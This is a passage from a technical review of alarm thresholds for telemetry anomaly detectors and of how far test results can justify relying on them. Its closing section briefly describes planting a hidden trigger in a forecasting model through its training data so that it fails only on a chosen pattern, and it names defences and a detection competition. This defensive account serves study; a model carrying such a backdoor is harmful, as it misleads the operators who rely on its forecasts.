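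A common threshold is the average of the scores plus some multiple of their standard deviation. *VUS* (2025), a paper on scoring methods, explains that this is unreliable because faults raise the standard deviation of a working detector's scores, so a recording with more faults gets a higher threshold. Sensor noise also shifts the threshold. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* adds that constant thresholds quickly become less accurate when a machine's behaviour changes, and that researchers have done little work on adaptive ones.

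### Telemanom's dynamic threshold

Telemanom, NASA's forecasting detector, sets a new threshold for each batch of 70 minutes of data:

1. It smooths the forecasting errors and takes the last 2,100 of them, which cover 35 hours.
2. It computes their average μ and standard deviation σ, and lists candidate thresholds μ + *z*σ, with *z* running from 2.5 to 10 in steps of 0.5.
3. For each candidate, it removes the errors above the threshold and measures how far the average and the standard deviation fall (Δμ and Δσ).
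4. It chooses the candidate with the highest value of

(Δμ/μ + Δσ/σ) / (*n* + *s*²),

where *n* is the number of errors above the threshold and *s* is the number of separate stretches they form. Ten high errors in one stretch give a denominator of 11, and ten isolated ones give 110. The rule therefore favours thresholds that pick out a few compact bursts.

Hundman and colleagues used the same forecasts to compare the dynamic threshold with a rule that assumes the errors follow a bell curve. With pruning, which the next part explains, the dynamic threshold found 84 faults, while the bell-curve rule found 70 at the same precision. The errors did not follow a bell curve on any channel.

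### Pruning weak alarms

The dynamic threshold alone flags too much. The published rates imply that it found 89 faults but raised 93 false alarms. Hundman and colleagues so added a second step, pruning, which ranks the flagged stretches by their highest error and puts the highest unflagged error at the end of the list. The software then finds the last large percentage drop in the list and discards every stretch below it.

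In the team's example, the errors in two flagged stretches peak at 0.01396 and 0.01072, and the highest unflagged error is 0.00994. The drop from the first peak to the second is 23%, and the drop from the second peak to the highest unflagged error is 7%. With a minimum drop of 10%, only the first stretch remains an alarm, because the second peak is too close to ordinary noise.

Pruning with a minimum drop of 13% cut false alarms from 93 to 12 and detected faults from 89 to 84. All five lost faults were on the SMAP satellite. On the Curiosity rover, pruning removed six of eight false alarms without losing any detected faults. The team tuned the settings on these same faults, so an operator will probably see a somewhat worse trade-off.

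Pruning in the ESA benchmark is a different method, which sets a minimum error below which nothing counts as an anomaly. The original Telemanom code used a minimum of 0.05, which was much too high for the ESA data. Kotowski and colleagues set it to 0.007 by hand, a choice they call highly subjective.

On the Mission 1 subset, this minimum raised precision from 0.148 to 0.999 and cut recall from 0.894 to 0.424. It removed every false alarm, up to 340 of them, since even one left would have limited precision to about 0.97. It also lost about 31 events, only two of them anomalies and the rest rare nominal events. The tradeoff was much worse elsewhere in the benchmark, as the spacecraft section showed. The same minimum lost every anomaly on the Mission 2 subset and left precision low on the full set of Mission 1 channels.

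### Extreme-value thresholds

Engineers usually want a threshold that normal data will rarely exceed, and they have few normal scores that extreme. Extreme-value methods fit a curve to the highest scores only and extend it beyond them. Alcarria and colleagues use the most common version, called peaks over threshold, on the ESA data. The threshold is

*T* = *u* + (σ/ξ) × [(*p*/α)^ξ − 1].

- *u* is a preliminary threshold, here the 98th percentile of the calibration scores.
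- *p* is the share of those scores above *u*, about 2%.
- σ and ξ are the scale and shape of the curve fitted to the amounts by which scores exceed *u*.
- α is the share of normal scores that should exceed the final threshold, here 1%.

When ξ is close to zero, the formula becomes *u* + σ ln(*p*/α), or about *u* + 0.69σ with these settings. If fewer than 30 scores exceed *u*, the software uses the 99th percentile instead.

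These settings make little use of the method's strength, which is estimating thresholds more extreme than any score in the data. Mission 1 has a reading every 30 seconds, so a month contains about 86,400 scores, roughly 860 of them in the top 1%. Reading the 99th percentile directly from the data would give nearly the same threshold.

The team also smooths the threshold. Each month's value is 5% of the newly calculated threshold plus 95% of the old one, and the threshold can change by at most 5% a month. If the scores permanently move to a new level, the threshold takes more than 13 months to move halfway to its new value.

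| | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.852 | 0.721 |
| Recall | 0.408 | 0.621 |
| F0.5 | 0.700 | 0.698 |
| True negative rate | 0.977 | 0.801 |

On Mission 2, the detector flagged a fifth of normal readings (a true negative rate of about 80%), which is 20 times the 1% target. The team warns that α does not guarantee a false-alarm rate. The slow threshold may be part of the cause, because it barely moves while monthly retraining can change the scale of the model's scores.

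Another rule merges detections less than six hours apart into one event. This spares engineers repeated alarms, but a detector that flagged one reading every five hours would produce a single unbroken alarm.

The F0.5 scores are far above the ESA benchmark's best results on all channels, but the comparison is uneven because the benchmark tests only the second half of each mission, while Alcarria and colleagues tested almost all of both. On Mission 1, their running score was above 0.9 during an early period with many similar events and later settled between 0.7 and 0.8.

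They also chose a different kind of model for each mission after analysing the complete data, including the period they tested on. They say they used this analysis only to justify the choice of model, not to set thresholds. But an operator in the second month of a mission would have to choose a model without that analysis. They suggest starting with a generic detector and choosing the model later, but generic detectors did poorly in their preliminary experiments.

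### How retraining can hide a slow fault

Monthly retraining lets a detector adapt to harmless ageing, but it also makes the detector adapt to slow faults. For example, a detector might flag readings more than three standard deviations from the average in its training data. If a fault moves a channel's average by half a standard deviation each month, retraining can move the detector's average along with it, and the detector may never flag the drift.

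| Months since training on healthy data | Total shift, in standard deviations | Readings flagged, model never retrained | Readings flagged, model retrained monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 16% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 3 | 50% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 6 | 99.9% | 0.6% |

The retrained detector compares each month only with the month before, so it flags almost nothing even after a year. Filtering outliers before training, as Alcarria and colleagues do, doesn't help, because no single reading is an outlier within its month.

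Telemanom has a similar risk over a shorter time. In the SMAP pilot, the team retrained Telemanom's networks every three days. The threshold also depends on the last 35 hours of errors, so a fault that lasts longer becomes part of the history used to evaluate new errors. An engineer could keep an old model running next to the retrained one and investigate when their predictions diverge. The old model would also react to ageing and seasonal changes, so someone would still have to decide which changes are harmless.

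### Thresholds that follow operating conditions

A threshold can also depend on what the machine is doing. *Flight-State-Driven Threshold Optimization Framework for Rotorcraft HUMS* (2025) tests this on vibration readings from the gearboxes of helicopters in service. The method removes spikes from past readings and sets the threshold at the average plus five standard deviations. It then compares 45 flight measurements, such as rotor speed and oil temperature, with those of 100 ordinary flights, and raises the threshold by up to 50% if the flight is unusual.

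The existing thresholds produced at least one alarm on 20.2% of flights outside the periods around known faults. The new method reduced this to about 3.0% and still raised alarms before the fault that maintenance had confirmed. Two simpler methods that only cleaned the data and reset the thresholds also cut false alarms substantially, so the flight measurements account for only part of the improvement. The data contain few confirmed faults, and the researchers calculated the thresholds from the same flights they used to evaluate them.

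Raising the threshold in unusual conditions could also hide a fault that creates those conditions. For example, a damaged gear might heat the oil, making the flight look unusual and raising the threshold for the gear's own vibration.

### Persistence rules

Many alarm rules require the score to stay high for some time. If a detector flags 1% of normal windows and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. In the first section's example of a spacecraft with 1,000 channels, requiring three flags in a row would reduce 480 false alarms a day to one every three weeks.

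Telemetry errors are not independent, because a manoeuvre or a noisy sensor can disturb many successive windows, and overlapping windows share data. In ATHMoS, one glitch can fall inside three successive overlapping windows. The table compares the two cases, assuming that the detector has a 70% chance of flagging each faulty window, independently of the others.

| Rule | False-alarm rate, independent errors | False-alarm rate, if 80% of false flags lead to another | Faults lasting 2 windows found | Faults lasting 10 windows found |
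|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flagged window | 1% | 1% | 91% | almost 100% |
| Three in a row | 0.0001% | 0.64% | 0% | 86% |

If errors repeat in consecutive windows, the 480 false flags a day would form about 96 runs, and 61 of these would last at least three windows. A rule that requires three consecutive flags would therefore remove about a third of the false alarms, but it would also miss every fault shorter than three windows.

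Moon and colleagues designed a more flexible rule, called consistent detection, for their seldom-driven vehicles. It raises an alarm if the score stays above the threshold for a set time or spikes repeatedly within a longer period. The second condition catches intermittent faults, which a rule requiring three windows in a row could miss. In one example, a vehicle had a defective fuel injector, and the two times were one hour and 50 hours of engine running. A simple threshold raised an alarm almost at once, while consistent detection waited until the spikes became more frequent.

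Ignoring isolated spikes let the team lower the threshold and detect some previously missed faults. But the detector cannot find a fault whose signs all fall within one hour, because the first and last spikes must be at least that far apart. This limit is acceptable for a coolant leak that develops over days of driving, but it would be dangerous for a helicopter tail rotor that gives its first warning one flight before it fails.

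### Cumulative sums

A persistence rule treats a score just above the threshold like one far above it, and a single low score resets the count. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the amounts by which scores exceed a reference level. Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues (2025), in *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*, apply one to simulated valves for a reusable space launcher. An autoencoder compresses each window of 0.1 seconds, and a classifier trained on labelled faults estimates the probability *x* that the window is faulty. The sum is

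*C*ᵢ = max(0, *C*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − *T* − *k*),

where *T* is the reference probability and *k* is an allowance that makes the sum grow more slowly. The detector raises an alarm when *C* exceeds a limit. With *T* = 0.75, *k* = 0 and a limit of 4, a steady probability of 0.95 adds 0.20 per window and triggers the alarm after 21 windows. A probability of 0.80 takes 81 windows, and 0.70 never triggers it.

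The team reports using *T* = 0.75, a limit of 4 and *k* = 2. With this formula, the sum would never rise above zero at *k* = 2, because a probability is at most 1. The software must use a different formula or a different value of *k*.

The detector raised false alarms on 3% of normal runs in one test set and 6% in another, and missed about a third of the faulty runs in both. Nineteen of its 21 false alarms came in the longest type of run, which gives the sum more time to reach the limit. This could be a serious problem for a real launcher engine, which runs steadily for a long time. Raising *T* to 0.92 cut the false alarms from 21 to one, but missed faults rose from about 30% to 40%. The team made this change after seeing the errors, so the one remaining false alarm is a best case.

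Accumulating evidence over time helped the detector find faults that barely changed the signals, but it found them slowly. On the longest runs, it needed about 0.2 seconds on average to find an abnormal load and 29 seconds to find abnormal inertia, which looks much more like normal operation.

### Conformal thresholds

A conformal threshold can limit the chance that a normal score triggers an alarm to a chosen rate, α. An engineer sets aside *n* normal scores that the model did not train on, sorts them from lowest to highest, and uses the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. The limit holds if a new normal score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. With 999 scores and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th score. With fewer than 99 scores, no finite threshold can guarantee 1%.

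The Mercedes-Benz powertrain detector, whose threshold was the highest held-back score, used a special case of this rule.

The guarantee holds even if the scores don't follow a bell curve or the detector is poor. But it covers only the average false alarm rate over all normal data, so the false alarms could all come during start-ups, and it doesn't limit missed faults. It also fails when the machine drifts, because new scores are no longer distributed like the old ones. As the earlier example of an ageing machine showed, even a small shift can multiply the false alarms.

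Basora and colleagues use a conformal threshold for a separate check, which warns that data resemble neither normal operation nor the known faults. They set the target false-alarm rate, α, to 1% per window. The guarantee assumes independent samples, as they note, but their successive windows share 90% of their readings. When a single unusual window triggered a warning for the whole run, the check gave false warnings on 9 of 60 runs in one fault class and on none in the other classes. Avoiding all nine would have meant requiring at least 2,107 unusual windows in a run before warning. They chose 100, which kept false warnings to about 1% of runs.

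The check caught every artificial run designed to look unfamiliar, but their errors were so large that any reasonable threshold would have caught them. Basora and colleagues say real cases may be harder.

### Learning from operators

Engineers who investigate alarms can tell the software which ones were false. Hundman and colleagues use these labels to set a minimum score for each channel that raises alarms too often. The score measures how far a stretch's highest error lies above the threshold. If engineers have confirmed several false alarms on a channel, the minimum is set near the highest score among those alarms, and the software ignores anything that scores lower. The team says this played an important role in improving precision in early versions of its system, especially for harmless behaviour that is infrequent but happens at regular intervals.

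The method assumes that a real fault will score higher than the harmless events on its channel. If a routine heater test produces a score of 0.6, the detector will ignore a heater fault that scores 0.5. A detector that remembers the shape of the harmless event could be more selective. For example, a nearest-neighbour method could add the event to its stored examples, so that later events of the same kind would match it closely. Kotowski and colleagues consider this possible in theory.

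Feedback also tends to shift the threshold toward fewer alarms, because engineers can report the false alarms they see but usually don't learn of a missed fault until it causes damage. Each round of feedback will make the detector less sensitive unless someone adds the missed faults to the records and checks the settings against them.

### Faults that no rule can recover

All these rules work on the model's scores. Combining scores over time can reveal a weak fault if it raises the average score at least slightly. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, averaging *n* of them makes the gap between the average faulty and normal scores √*n* times as large, measured in standard deviations. The table shows the share of faults detected when the threshold allows 1% false alarms.

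| Average rise in the score during a fault | One window | Average of 16 windows | Average of 64 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 3% | 37% | 95% |
| 2 standard deviations | 37% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Persistence rules and cumulative sums help most in the middle row, but only if the fault lasts long enough. Collecting 64 non-overlapping 90-minute windows takes four days, and correlated errors would increase the time needed.

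In the first row, no amount of waiting helps. Two deep networks in the testbed study described earlier did even worse, usually scoring difficult attacks as more normal than normal data. Lowering the threshold for such a detector adds false alarms faster than it detects faults.

Hundman and colleagues regard the 84.8% recall they achieved without pruning as roughly the highest any threshold could reach with their network's forecasts. Detecting the other 16 faults would require better forecasts, which they hoped to get by giving the network more detailed information about commands. Basora and colleagues began with ten simulated fault types but dropped seven because they overlapped too much with normal operation or with one another. Their miss rate of about a third therefore applies only to the three types that were easiest to separate.

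Moon and colleagues focused on alarm rules because several kinds of autoencoder had detected faults about equally well in their earlier work. Even with the new rules, one coolant leak went undetected.

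## When is it justified to rely on a detector?

Relying on a detector means investigating when it raises an alarm and leaving the machine alone when it doesn't. Psychologists call the first compliance and the second reliance. Either can be justified without the other. In the first section's example, where 100 of 100,000 windows were faulty, only 8% of the alarms were real, but the chance of a fault fell from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000 when there was no alarm.

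### How errors change what people do

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared the effects of false alarms and misses on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge failed in half of them.

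One group of eight students worked without help. The other groups heard spoken alerts from an automated aid. The aid was perfect for one group, prone to false alarms for another and prone to misses for the last. Both imperfect aids were right in 48 of the 80 trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect. In the table, d′ measures how well the students told failures from normal trials, and higher is better.

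| Aid | Correct alerts | False alarms | Missed failures | Students' d′ | Students' response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

The aid with false alarms caught every failure, but students did worse with it than with no aid. They agreed with 93% of its correct alerts and 35% of its false alarms. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to the correct alerts, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first.

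Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its few alerts in 0.37 seconds and caught about 95% of the failures it missed, because they kept watching the gauge. This made their joystick tracking less accurate. Their tracking error averaged 182, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students who had a perfect aid or none. Students who heard false alarms averaged 243, although the difference from 182 could be due to chance. The team measured tracking before any alert sounded in a trial, so false alarms seem to have made students distrust the aid even when it was silent.

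The experiment was small, and its conditions differ from a control room's. Failures were so common that 56% of the false-alarm-prone aid's alerts were real, whereas the best precision of any detector on all the channels of an ESA mission was 6%. The students could also check their one gauge in a second or two, but an engineer can't check 1,000 silent channels that way. A miss-prone detector would therefore probably do more harm in practice than it did in the experiment.

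*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison, in which 68 people monitored simulated drones with the help of a collision-avoidance aid. Dixon and colleagues had suspected that false alarms do more damage partly because people notice them at once but can overlook misses, so Jackson and colleagues made both kinds of error equally noticeable. People complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one, but their trust fell by a similar amount with either. The imperfect aids were right 70% of the time, and trust grew during the experiment only with the perfect aid, according to *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025). Yamani, a member of the team, considers error rates of about 30% unrealistically high.

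Other experiments agree only in part. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* reports that people in a simulated baggage search found targets faster with a miss-prone aid than with a false-alarm-prone one. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, people ignored hazard warnings once these included false alarms, however reliable the warnings were overall. The paper also cites driving studies in which compliance hardly changed with the false-alarm rate. In one study, false alarms helped because people who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

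*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a synthesis by Wickens and Dixon suggesting that people may do better unaided when an aid's reliability is below 70–75%. This threshold doesn't apply to telemetry, because it is based on the share of correct judgements in experiments where the thing to be detected is common. When faults are rare, a detector can be right far more than 75% of the time and still raise mostly false alarms.

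### What engineers want from an alarm

ESA's engineers helped Kotowski and colleagues write nine requirements for a detector. It must give a clear yes or no, since engineers can't work from abstract scores alone. It should also list the affected channels, which would save effort on a spacecraft with thousands of them. The team expects this would also make engineers trust the detector more. The engineers ranked avoiding false alarms as most important, followed by finding the anomalies, naming the affected subsystems and channels, and raising only one alarm per anomaly.

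None of the algorithms the team reviewed met all nine requirements, and the requirements can conflict. For example, pruning removed most of Telemanom's false alarms but made the detector worse at identifying the affected channels. The team concluded that widely used detectors are not yet suitable for effective deployment, even after it adapted them.

Industrial standards also limit how many alarms one person should receive. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the limits for a large process plant with a central control room.

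| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Time in an alarm flood (more than ten alarms in ten minutes) | less than 1% | more than 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a long time, such as 24 hours | fewer than 5 | more than 20 |

Two of the documents behind these targets have newer editions: IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).

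The acceptable average alarm rate depends on how long an operator needs to notice an alarm, find the cause, choose an action, carry it out and check that it worked. Hollifield, whose employer sells alarm-management services, allows ten minutes for this in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, which makes about 150 alarms a day acceptable and about 300 the most a person can manage. An acceptable average can still hide bursts of alarms. Hollifield gives the example of a plant that averaged 138 alarms a day over a week, but had 118 within 40 minutes on one occasion and 134 within 30 minutes on another. If an operator can handle at most ten alarms in ten minutes, about 182 of these 252 went unattended. A learned detector could produce similar bursts when a manoeuvre disturbs many channels at once.

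A detector can stay within these limits and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it checks 1,000 channels, each with 48 windows a day, and one window in 1,000 is faulty. With a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, it raises about 139 alarms a day, of which 31% are real. Ten minutes may also be far too little time to investigate an alarm that shows only that the data look unusual. If each investigation takes two hours, an engineer can finish four in a working day.

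### What a perfect test result proves

Suppose a detector finds all *n* faults in a test. If its true miss rate is *m* and the faults are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject values of *m* that would make the result less than 5% likely, which leaves a 95% upper bound of

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n* this is roughly 3/*n*.

| Faults detected without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate | A test of this size |
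|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Tail rotor failures to which GE's models responded |
| 9 | 28% | Anomalies in the test half of ESA's Mission 2 |
| 23 | 12% | Engine faults in the recordings supplied to Coursey and colleagues |
| 47 | 6% | Faulty powertrain runs, if TeVAE had found them all |
| 299 | 1% | Nearly three times NASA's 105 faults |

A detector that misses 28% of faults would still find all nine faults in one test out of twenty, so 28% is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate when a test of nine faults has no misses. The bound is higher if the detector misses any of the nine. Pruned Telemanom missed five of the 55 anomalies on ESA's Mission 1, an observed miss rate of 9%, and the same method gives an upper bound of 18%.

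Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, use the formula the other way round, to choose the size of a test:

*N* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*),

where *c* is the confidence and *p* the highest acceptable failure probability. With *c* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.01, *N* is 298.1, so the test needs 299 faults. They work on software that estimates shoppers' ages, where passing an under-age customer is the serious error, much like missing a fault.

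Requiring a detector to catch all 299 faults also rejects many good detectors. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a test that tolerates some failures by putting an interval of ±*z*√(*p̂*/*n*) around the observed failure rate *p̂*, where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the true rate is about half the limit *p*₀, the interval must extend less than *p*₀/2 on each side to stay below the limit. That requires about 2*z*²/*p*₀ cases, or about 770 faults for a limit of 1%.

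These numbers hold only if the test faults are independent and resemble future ones. TeVAE's 47 faulty runs cover only four types of fault, and 16 runs with the same wrong wheel diameter are closer to one fault than to 16. If only the four types count as independent, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 53% even if the detector caught every fault.

A team can also make a test easier by adjusting the detector to it. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set the threshold after the test, at the point where the software catches every serious case, and warn that this can make the result look better than it should. If a team lowers a threshold until it just catches all nine known faults, the next fault has a one in ten chance of scoring below it, assuming that fault is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. One odd fault can also force the threshold very low, which causes more false alarms.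 In a simulation by Ivrissimtzis and colleagues, the software produced more false alarms in a test with 600 cases than in one with 1,500 because of a single badly misjudged case.

Trying many settings makes a perfect result by luck more likely. A detector that misses 30% of faults has a 4% chance of finding all nine faults in a test. If a team tries 35 such detectors, the number of combinations of score and time period that Moon and colleagues tried on their vehicles, the chance that at least one finds all nine is 76%. This assumes that the 35 err independently, and versions of one detector usually don't, so the real chance would be lower.

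The rule of 3/*n* also applies to false alarms. The 2025 competition entry on the Linköping engine raised no false alarms in about 46 minutes of healthy running. If false alarms occur at random times, the true rate could still be as high as four an hour. On new driving cycles, the entry was then in alarm for more than half of the healthy time. To show that a detector raises less than one false alarm a month, an operator needs about three months of healthy operation without a false alarm.

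### Why testing cannot reach aviation's failure rates

Some safety requirements are far stricter than 1%. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* cites the protection software for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, which was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands, and a flight-control system, which might have to fail less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes 2,995 demands without a failure, which engineers can simulate if they know what a demand looks like.

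The aviation figure is out of reach. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. The expected duration of a test that runs until the first failure is that time divided by the number of copies running:

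| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure gives a very poor estimate of the rate, so a sound test would take even longer. Fixing bugs along the way and extrapolating the improvement does not solve the problem. When Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, tried this for one experimental program, they calculated that it would take about 340,000 years just to find the 23rd bug, the last one they needed to find.

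They found an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. A program that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to process it would need about 1.3 years of testing. A telemetry detector that checks a window every half hour could probably also be run faster than real time, but testing it requires real faults, which occur only as fast as machines break.

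A miss matters only when there is a fault, so a detector doesn't have to meet a one-in-a-billion target by itself. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, and undetected faults must occur less than once in a billion hours. The detector may then miss one fault in 10,000. Demonstrating this would require almost 30,000 faults without a miss, and that many faults would take about three billion flight hours to occur.

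*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) argues that absolute guarantees are infeasible in practice because the environment is uncertain, but that statistical ones are achievable. A statistical guarantee is a small upper bound on the model's error rate in operation that holds with a chosen confidence. The upper bounds above are guarantees of this kind, and they no longer apply when the data change, for example because the machine ages or enters a new regime. The paper therefore adds a monitor that checks whether each new input lies within the region where testers have confirmed the model's behaviour. The monitor can also be wrong, so testers need to measure its error rate.

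### Advising a person, adding to fixed limits, or acting alone

How much proof a detector needs depends on what its alarm sets off.

| Design | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed fault |
|---|---|---|
| Advises a person | Time to investigate, and some trust in later alarms | The fault continues until someone notices it another way |
| Added to fixed limits | The same, and possibly slower responses to limit alarms | None if a limit catches the fault; otherwise the same as without the detector |
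| Acts alone | An unnecessary shutdown or safe mode every time | The full damage, since nobody is watching |

A detector needs the least proof when it only advises a person. If engineers keep up their usual checks, a detector that finds a third of the faults those checks miss is useful even if most of its alarms are false, as long as the alarms take little effort to investigate. It needs more proof once the operator starts to rely on it and drops other checks, because a missed fault then does as much harm as it would if the detector acted alone.

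HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes alarms that merely help from alarms that a plant relies on for protection. Under its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm that reduces risk by a factor of more than ten is part of a safety instrumented system, the formal term for automatic protection. That system can include the operator's response, so the alarm and operator together must fail less than one time in ten. If a detector misses 5% of faults and the operator mishandles 5% of the alarms, 9.75% of faults get through, just meeting the requirement. Showing that a detector's miss rate is below 5% takes 59 faults without a miss, but the test half of ESA's Mission 1 has only 55 anomalies.

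Adding a detector to existing limits cannot increase the number of missed faults, as long as the limits stay in place and engineers respond to an alarm from either. The improvement depends on how much their missed faults overlap. Suppose the limits miss 40% of faults and the detector misses 30%. If their misses are independent, 12% of faults get past both. If the limits also miss every fault the detector misses, 30% get past both.

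It is risky to assume that a learned detector and a set of limits fail independently. Butler and Finelli make the same point about separately written programs that check one another, which engineers had hoped would fail independently. Both the detector and the limits will probably catch a large jump in temperature, and both may miss a slow drift. The detector's recall over all faults is therefore a poor measure of what it adds to the limits. A better measure is its recall on the faults that the limits miss, such as the 147 events in the ESA data that stayed within the normal range of every channel.

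False alarms from the detector add to those from the limits. If they all appear in one list, operators may start double-checking every alarm, as Dixon's students did. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the detector's alarms a lower priority. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends that about 80% of a plant's alarms have low priority and only 5% high priority, so a new detector's alarms would fit in the low-priority group.

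When a detector triggers actions automatically, acting on an alarm is worthwhile on average if the detector's precision exceeds *A* / (*A* + *L*), where *A* is the harm done by an unnecessary action and *L* is the loss that a timely action prevents. Pruned Telemanom's precision on all the channels of Mission 1 was 5%, so an automatic response would be worthwhile only if the loss it prevented were more than 19 times the harm of a needless response. Putting a spacecraft into safe mode may meet that condition, since it loses observing time but rarely leads to the loss of the spacecraft. The threshold also depends on the situation, because shutting down an engine does little harm on the ground but can be disastrous in flight.

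When false alarms are expensive, engineers tend to set high thresholds and miss more faults, as on the Mercedes-Benz test bench. Missing about 20 of 47 faults is tolerable where a missed fault wastes bench time, but would not be if the detector were the only protection for people on board.

Airbus Helicopters already uses learned models on its customers' fleets, and its experience suggests that trust needs work both before and after a model enters service. Maisonneuve (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Models in Health and Usage Monitoring*, draws on this work to set out a framework that identifies the factors that make a model trustworthy during development and operation, and assigns methods to each. Maisonneuve applied it to two models that estimate a quantity instead of classifying data as normal or faulty. One monitors main gearbox lubrication as part of FlyScan, the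 company's predictive maintenance service. The other tracks the loads on dampers that limit the rotor blades' back-and-forth movement.

Maisonneuve reports that the methods improved confidence in both models' predictions and calls the framework a first iteration. Well-founded confidence helps an engineer decide when to ignore a prediction, but a count of missed faults and false alarms is still needed to show how often the engineer's decisions turn out right.

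### Rules for aircraft, cars and industrial plants

Europe's rules for AI in aviation are still in preparation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported a three-month consultation and a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

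In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as moving towards such domain-specific requirements. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) called its approach human-centred, risk-based and covering the whole life cycle. The paper also covers a proposed third issue of the agency's guidance, the AI Concept Paper.

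EASA based its proposal on the part of the AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. The system must keep records of its operation, and people must be able to oversee it. The requirement for sufficiently representative data is demanding for a detector trained on normal data. A dataset that lacks a season, a start-up or a rare manoeuvre is incomplete, and undetected faults in it are errors. A developer could support a claim of coverage by listing the machine's operating regimes, with the hours of data and the false-alarm rate for each.

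In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for safety and AI in road vehicles. It treats inadequate model output as a source of danger, alongside hardware failures. It covers datasets from their requirements to their maintenance and includes measures for after a vehicle goes on sale. This suits detectors well, since a car's sensors age and its owner may drive in conditions missing from the training data.

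The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives industry guidance, not requirements, on AI and functional safety, the engineering of protective systems that must work when needed. It classifies uses of AI by how directly the model affects a safety function. A detector that can shut down a plant therefore needs a much stronger case than one whose alarms go only to a maintenance engineer.

### Tampering

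The tests in this section assume that nobody has interfered with the detector. Someone with access to the training data or the training process could plant a hidden trigger in a forecasting model, so that it gives a false forecast when a particular pattern appears in its input but otherwise behaves normally. A standard test is unlikely to reveal the trigger, because the test data would not contain the pattern. ESA has run a competition, the "Trojan horse hunt", to find such triggers. Operators can reduce the risk by controlling who can change the training data and the model, and by keeping independent limit checks on critical channels.
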